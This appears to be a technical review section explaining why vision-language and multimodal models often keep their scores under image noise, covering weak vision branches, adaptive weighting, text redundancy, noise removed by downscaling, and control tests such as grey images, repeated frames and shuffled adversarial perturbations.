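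Accuracy without images also depends on the model. VLM-RobustBench reports that Qwen3-VL-4B and Gemma-3-12B scored 24.4% and 22.2% on MMMU-Pro without images, about half of the 47.9% that *Mirage* reports for GPT-5.1. Different prompts and numbers of options may explain some of the gap, but a model with more knowledge can probably rule out more wrong answers. Each new generation of language models may therefore answer more questions without the image, even on a benchmark that required it in 2024.

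Language priors can explain why noise does little harm on MicroVQA or on ordinary commonsense questions, but not on POPE, where answering without the image does no better than chance. Qwen3-VL-8B still kept 87% of what it gained from seeing the image when noise made up half of the picture, so it must have obtained those answers from the noisy photographs. Under moderate noise, Lee and colleagues' GLM-5.3 system also kept what it gained from the images on MMMU-Pro, so it too must have used the noisy images.

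## When the vision branch carries little weight or filters out the noise

Even when a question requires the image, noise can leave a model's score unchanged because of how the model works. The vision branch may have too little influence on the answer for image damage to matter, or the model may rely more on the text when the image looks bad. Much of the noise may also disappear before it reaches the encoder.

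### How one branch can stay weak

Suppose a classifier receives an image and a text. Each branch gives every class a score, and the classifier adds the two scores and converts the sums into probabilities p. Peng, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Balanced Multimodal Learning via On-the-fly Gradient Modulation*, analyse how such a network learns. The gradient of the loss with respect to the summed score is

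p − 1 for the correct class, and p for every other class

Both branches learn from this same factor, multiplied by their own features. Neither gets a separate signal about how well it would do alone.

With two classes, let t be the text branch's score advantage for the correct class and v the image branch's. The probability of the correct class is then 1/(1 + e^−(t+v)).

| Text score t | Image score v | Probability of correct class | Size of the shared factor |
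|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50.0% | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0 | 95.3% | 0.047 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 97.1% | 0.029 |

If the text is easier to learn from, the text score t reaches 3 while the image score v is still near zero. The factor then shrinks to a tenth of its initial value, so the image branch learns slowly from then on. At v = 0.5, the factor would be 0.38 for an image branch trained alone, about 13 times as large as in the joint network. Noise that reduces the joint network's image score from 0.5 to zero lowers the probability from 97.1% to 95.3% and doesn't change the predicted label.

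The factor shrinks only for examples that the text branch already gets right. For an example it gets wrong, with t = −2, the factor is 0.88, so the image branch can still learn from the text branch's mistakes. A branch should stay weak mainly when the other fits nearly all the training examples, perhaps by memorising them.

### Evidence from jointly trained networks

Extra input can lower accuracy. Wang, Tran and Feiszli (2019), in *What Makes Training Multi-modal Classification Networks Hard?*, trained networks to recognise 400 human actions in the Kinetics videos. A network that used only the video frames was right 72.6% of the time. Adding sound lowered this to 71.4%, and adding both sound and optical flow (a map of motion between frames) lowered it to 70.0%. The larger networks could have matched the smaller one if training had set the weights of the extra inputs to zero, but it did not.

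Wang and colleagues blame overfitting rather than a shrinking gradient. The joint networks had higher accuracy on the training videos and lower accuracy on new ones, and sound overfitted fastest. To fix this, they give each input its own classifier and loss, and put more weight on the losses that improve results on held-out videos with little overfitting. Accuracy with sound rose to 75.8%, so the sound contained useful information.

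Peng and colleagues tested the gradient explanation on CREMA-D, which contains short clips of actors expressing emotions, and on VGGSound, which contains videos of everyday sounds. At each training step, they estimated the probability each branch assigned to the correct class. If one branch's estimate was ρ times the other's, with ρ above 1, they multiplied that branch's gradient by 1 − tanh(αρ), where α is a setting between 0 and 1. With ρ = 2 and α = 0.5, the stronger branch keeps 24% of its gradient. They also added random noise to the gradients, which can help a network generalise.

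| Network | CREMA-D | VGGSound |
|---|---|---|
| Sound only | 52.5% | 44.3% |
| Images only | 41.9% | 31.0% |
| Both, ordinary training | 51.7% | 49.1% |
| Both, rebalanced gradients | 59.0% | – |
| Both, gradient noise only | 60.2% | 50.3% |
| Both, rebalanced gradients and noise | 61.9% | 50.6% |

Gradient noise alone, without rebalancing anything, provides more than eight of the ten points gained on CREMA-D, so the gain is weaker evidence for the gradient explanation than it looks. In a more direct experiment, they froze the encoders of a jointly trained VGGSound network and fitted a new classifier to each. Both encoders did worse than ones trained separately, and the image encoder lost more.

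Joint training may fail to make good use of an input even if that input is no harder to learn from. Huang, Lin and colleagues (2022) prove in *Modality Competition* that a simplified two-branch network, when trained jointly, learns only some of its inputs properly. It learns the input that happens to correlate better with its encoder's random starting weights. In their experiment on classifying items from pictures and text, the jointly trained image encoder had zero accuracy on some classes that an image-only network could partly recognise.

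Joint training can also harm both branches. Yarici and AlRegib (*MER-DG*, 2026) trained networks on video and sound from several kitchens and compared the features for the same action in familiar and unfamiliar kitchens. Compared with separate training, joint training made these features about 20% less similar for video and 14% to 29% less similar for sound. They argue that the encoders learn which sights and sounds occur together in particular kitchens, and that these pairings don't hold elsewhere.

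These results don't transfer directly to VLMs. When developers freeze a VLM's pretrained encoder, joint training can't leave the encoder undeveloped, but the projector and language model still have to learn to use its output. The language model can predict many answer words from the text at the first step, and for those words the shared factor is already small. This could plausibly lead a VLM to develop a weak vision branch, but confirming it would require comparing training runs.

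### Images that hardly affect the output

In *See-Saw Modality Balance*, Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2025) combined a frozen vision transformer with a frozen text encoder and trained only the layers that join them. The test noise turned 30% of the image black or white at random, and a black image served as the no-image baseline. The table gives their ordinary model's scores on recognising dishes (Food-101), film genres (MM-IMDb) and hateful memes.

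| | Food-101 | MM-IMDb | Hateful Memes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image and text | 76.0 | 44.1 | 65.1 |
| Noisy image and text | 41.9 | 30.9 | 63.6 |
| Black image and text | 13.0 | 18.9 | 64.3 |
| Visual gain | 63.0 | 25.2 | 0.8 |
| Drop under noise | 34.1 | 13.2 | 1.5 |
| Share of visual gain lost | 54% | 52% | – |

The images add less than one point on Hateful Memes, so the model would seem robust to heavy noise if tested on that dataset alone. On the other two datasets, the same kind of noise removes more than half of what the images add, so the frozen encoder evidently does not filter it out. A separately trained image classifier could show whether the memes' images contain little usable information or the joint model fails to use it.

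Kwon and colleagues' training method, BalGrad, strengthens the weaker branch by bringing the two branches' predictions closer together. On Food-101, it raises the score with noisy images from 41.9 to 55.6. Part of this improvement comes from better use of the text, since the score with a black image also rises, to 25.5. The share of visual gain lost falls only from 54% to 45%.

The vision branch was even weaker in a machine translation study, *Impact of Visual Context on Noisy Multimodal NMT* (2023). Gain, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues fine-tuned a text model, already trained on 49.6 million sentence pairs, to translate short English picture descriptions into Hindi, Bengali and Malayalam with the picture as context. They removed articles, vowels and repeated letters from the English text to see whether the picture would help fill the gaps. BLEU measures how much a translation overlaps with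 a reference translation, and higher is better.

| Images in training | Images in the test | Average BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| None (text-only model) | None | 42.77 |
| Matching | Matching | 43.05 |
| Matching | Random | 43.35 |
| Matching | None | 43.07 |
| Random | Random | 43.18 |

Random pictures helped as much as matching ones, but the gains over the text-only model were well under one point, so the pictures may not have helped at all. The model combines its two inputs as (1 − λ) × text + λ × image, where λ is a learned gate. λ averaged 0.00078 with both matching and random pictures, so the pictures had almost no influence. Gain and colleagues suggest that the pictures act as random variation in training, which makes the model slightly more robust to misspelt text. Adding noise to the pictures would not change such a model's score.

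### Shifting weight away from a damaged image

A low weight on the image is useful if the model applies it only when the image is bad. Suppose image and text each give the correct class a score advantage of 2, and noise changes the image's to −3. With equal weights, the combined advantage is −0.5, so the model picks the wrong class. With weights of 0.1 for the image and 0.9 for the text, it is 1.5, so the model picks the correct one.

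Bertin-Johannet, Scipio and colleagues (2026), in *An Attention Mechanism for Robust Multimodal Integration in a Global Workspace Architecture*, built a small selector that sets such weights. Their model maps every input to a vector gᵢ in a shared space, the "workspace", and combines the vectors as

z = tanh( sum over i of αᵢgᵢ )

where the weights αᵢ add up to 1. The selector first mixes the inputs equally, then compares each one with the mixture and gives more weight to those that score higher. The researchers trained the workspace and its classifiers on clean data, froze them, and trained only the selector on corrupted data. Any gain in robustness must therefore come from the weights.

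On Simple Shapes, a synthetic dataset with images, text and lists of attributes, the selector had 4,544 trainable parameters. At most of the noise levels absent from its training, it held up better than two other systems with 20 to 25 times as many parameters. It also worked on new tasks without retraining. When the researchers had always corrupted one of the three inputs during training, the selector could still use a clean version of that input, with a loss of less than five points.

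The weight of a corrupted input fell as corruption increased, with a correlation of −0.64 on Simple Shapes and −0.29 on MM-IMDb. The Simple Shapes result is easier to achieve because the researchers added noise to the encoders' output vectors rather than to the pixels. On MM-IMDb, they corrupted the posters and synopses themselves, and the level of corruption explains only about 9% of the variation in the weights.

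A system that stays accurate under noise because it gives the image little weight is robust as a whole, but this does not mean that it can interpret noisy images. Giving the image less weight can't help if the image is the only source of the answer.

### When the text repeats what the image shows

If a caption mentions a red bus and the photograph shows one, noise in the photograph can't hide the colour. Ryan, Ip and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Captioning Multimodal Interaction Tuning*, divide the information that image and text provide about an answer into four parts:

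total = R + U_image + U_text + S

R is the redundant information, which both inputs contain. Each of the two U terms is the information that only one input contains, and S is the information available only from combining them, as in a joke that needs both picture and words.

Training sets for VLMs often keep R small so that the model has to use the image. Ryan and colleagues increased R by adding VLM-generated captions of some training images to the text. In SmolVLM models trained with captions on half of the examples, errors caused by misleading images fell by 38.3% and consistency rose by 16.8%, but errors caused by misleading text rose by 15.2% and errors involving both inputs rose by 42.9%. For the larger LLaVA-OneVision models, captioning a quarter of the examples reduced image-related errors by 34.4%, but captioning half reduced them by only 6.5%.

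They also added Gaussian, impulse and shot noise to images from GQA. Models trained with more captions generally kept more of their clean score, but they tended to do worse when the text was corrupted.

The researchers conclude that the models learned to use both inputs more regularly. The same results could mean that captions taught the models to rely more on text, making them less sensitive to image noise because they use the images less. On TextVQA, where the answer is usually written in the photograph, the smallest SmolVLM's score fell from 38.4 to 25.3, although the 2-billion-parameter version's rose slightly. Running the GQA test without images would show whether the models still benefit as much from seeing the images.

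### Noise that resizing removes

Many models shrink a photograph before the encoder processes it. Averaging each 4-by-4 block of pixels into one partly cancels independent noise. The average of n independent values with standard deviation σ has a standard deviation of σ/√n, so averaging 16 pixels reduces the noise to a quarter. ImageNet-C's strongest Gaussian noise drops from a standard deviation of 0.38 to 0.095, which is between the benchmark's two mildest levels.

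Changes that affect neighbouring pixels in the same way don't cancel:

| Change to the full-size image | After averaging blocks of 4 by 4 |
|---|---|
| Independent noise, σ = 0.38 | σ = 0.095 |
| Every pixel darker by 0.1 | Every pixel darker by 0.1 |
| Blur 8 pixels wide | Blur about 2 pixels wide |
| One-pixel checkerboard of ±0.04 | Nothing |
| Stripes of ±0.04, each 16 pixels wide | Stripes of ±0.04, each 4 pixels wide |

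A wide blur covers fewer pixels after resizing but the same part of the scene, so it still hides details that the small image could have shown. A blur narrower than four pixels does little extra harm, because resizing already removes such fine detail. Resizing leaves fog and smooth adversarial patterns almost unchanged, but it may erase an attacker's pattern of single-pixel dots.

Averaging doesn't remove all the effects of noise either. Programs clip pixel values to the range from 0 to 1, so noise can brighten a black pixel but not darken it. With σ = 0.38, a black area averages 0.15 and a white area averages 0.85, so the small image has less grain but also less contrast. The black and white specks that Kwon and colleagues used also reduce contrast. If specks replace 30% of the pixels, the average keeps only 70% of the original contrast.

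The order of the two steps can therefore change the noise level at the encoder by a factor of four. ImageNet-C's images are 224 by 224 pixels, so a network with that input size receives the noise at full strength. Adding the same noise to a large photograph before a VLM's own resizing makes the test much easier. A standard deviation therefore means little unless the paper or code also specifies the order and the image size. The noise also stays at full strength if the resizing method picks single pixels instead of averaging, or if the model accepts large images without shrinking them.

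The encoder can average out more of the noise. A vision transformer's first layer computes weighted sums over patches of, say, 16 by 16 pixels. Equal weights would reduce the standard deviation of independent noise to a sixteenth. That works for measuring the brightness of a wall but not for reading small print, because detecting fine strokes requires weights that change from pixel to pixel. If filtering explains a model's robustness, noise should hurt it more on questions about small text than on questions about large objects.

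The vision branch in Lee and colleagues' GLM-5.3 system may filter out moderate noise. Moderate noise did the system no detectable harm, but very strong noise erased about as much accuracy as the images had added. The loss would have been smaller if the branch carried little weight.

### Tests that separate the explanations

The next table shows what each explanation predicts for a model whose score hardly changes under moderate noise. "Adaptive weights" means that the model relies less on an image when the image looks damaged, and "redundancy" means that the text also contains what the image shows.

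| Test | Weak vision branch | Adaptive weights | Redundancy | Noise filtered out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold the image | Small drop | Drop to what the text supports | Small drop | Large drop |
| Use a grey image | Small drop | Drop to what the text supports | Small drop | Large drop |
| Use another clean image | Few answers change | Answers follow the new image | Depends on which input the model trusts | Answers follow the new image |
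| Add noise after resizing, not before | No difference | More weight moves to the text | Little difference | Larger drop |
| Test the vision branch alone | May be poor even when clean | Good when clean, worse in noise | Good when clean, worse in noise | Good in both |
| Measure answer margins in noise | Hardly any change | Smaller margins | Somewhat smaller margins | Hardly any change |
| Add a universal adversarial perturbation (UAP) | Usually little effect | Depends on whether the model detects it | Weaker effect | Large effect |

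A model can have several of these properties at once, so one test is rarely enough to identify them. Corrupting the text instead of the image helps test whether the two inputs are redundant. If they contain the same information, the model should still perform well when either one is corrupted.

Researchers can test the vision branch alone by freezing it and fitting a simple classifier to its output, as Peng and colleagues did. If the classifier performs well, the output contains the information it needs, but the language model may still not use that information.

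Answer margins are more sensitive than accuracy, but the margin has to be measured for the original answer. Confidence in whichever answer the model ranks highest can be misleading, since Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Calibrating Multimodal Learning*, found that it often rises when one input is missing. They also found that the same model relies too much on one input for some examples and on the other input for the rest, so an average over all questions can hide large effects in opposite directions.

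A universal adversarial perturbation (UAP) is a useful test alongside random noise. Researchers should add it at the encoder's input, after resizing, and compare its effect with that of a copy whose pixel changes are randomly shuffled across positions, which preserves the L2 and L-infinity norms. If the shuffled copy changes no answers and the original changes many, the vision branch affects the output, and the model's resistance to noise can't be due to ignoring the image altogether.

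LLaVA models with a CLIP encoder show a similar contrast between noise and adversarial attacks, although the attacks were specific to each image. Strong Gaussian noise lowered one such model's GQA score by only a few points, while the stronger of Malik and colleagues' attacks reduced accuracy on other datasets to zero.

A successful attack doesn't show that the model normally makes much use of the image. In the two-branch example, a clean image contributes only 0.5 to a total of 3.5. An attacker who can push the image score to −4 changes the total to 3 − 4 = −1 and flips the label. The branch contributes little on ordinary images only because training never made it produce large scores for them.

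### Grey frames and missing frames in a driving test

de Curtò, Plasencia and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Grounding in Zero-Shot Vision–Language Control*, applied several of these tests to VLMs that steer a simulated car. The model sees the road from above and chooses an action such as slowing down, stopping or moving left. The researchers repeated each request with the same prompt but a different image, and counted how often the model chose the same action as for the real frame. "Random pixels" replace the whole frame here, so this is not a test with added noise.

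| Model | Same frame again | Grey image | Random pixels | No image | Frame from another scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLM | – | 90.3% | – | 9.7% | – |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 97.9% | 39.6% | 39.6% | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| MiniCPM-V-4.5 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 98.6% |
| Kimi-K3 | 20.8% | 22.9% | 18.8% | 16.7% | 20.8% |

SmolVLM's action changed on 90% of frames when the image was withheld, but on only 10% when a plain grey rectangle replaced it. The action therefore depends far more on whether an image is present than on what the image shows. A no-image baseline can mix the effect of losing visual information with the effect of an unfamiliar input format, so a noise test should also include a grey image.

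MiniCPM-V-4.5 distinguishes roads from blank images and little else, but only the test with a frame from another scene reveals this. The grey-image test is misleading because the model stopped on every grey frame and slowed down on 142 of 144 real ones. Replacing a real frame with a grey one therefore always changed its action, even though it did almost the same thing on every road.

Kimi-K3 gave the same answer to an identical frame only 21% of the time, so its different answers to grey frames do not show that it depends on the image. Any test that counts changed answers, including tests with noise, needs a control that repeats the request with the same frame.

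Qwen2.5-VL-72B does use the image. The median distance to the car ahead was 5 metres when the model stopped, 27 metres when it slowed down and 33 metres when it moved left. It stopped on all grey, random and missing frames, so the 39.6% agreement is the share of real frames on which it also stopped. When the researchers mirrored the 50 frames on which it had moved left, it never moved right. It apparently responds to distance but not to which side is free. Moderate noise would probably leave a large, coarse feature such as distance intact.

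Driving scores are a weak measure of how much a system relies on vision. A program that always slowed down, and would score the same if every frame were noise, travelled 514 metres on average and crashed in 3% of runs. A scripted controller with exact knowledge of the scene travelled 445 metres and crashed in 38%.

The results also depend on the prompt. In a separate test of 100 requests, a grey image changed SmolVLM's action in 11% of cases with the standard prompt and 53% with a minimal prompt. A vision branch that seems to have no effect under one prompt may therefore matter under another.
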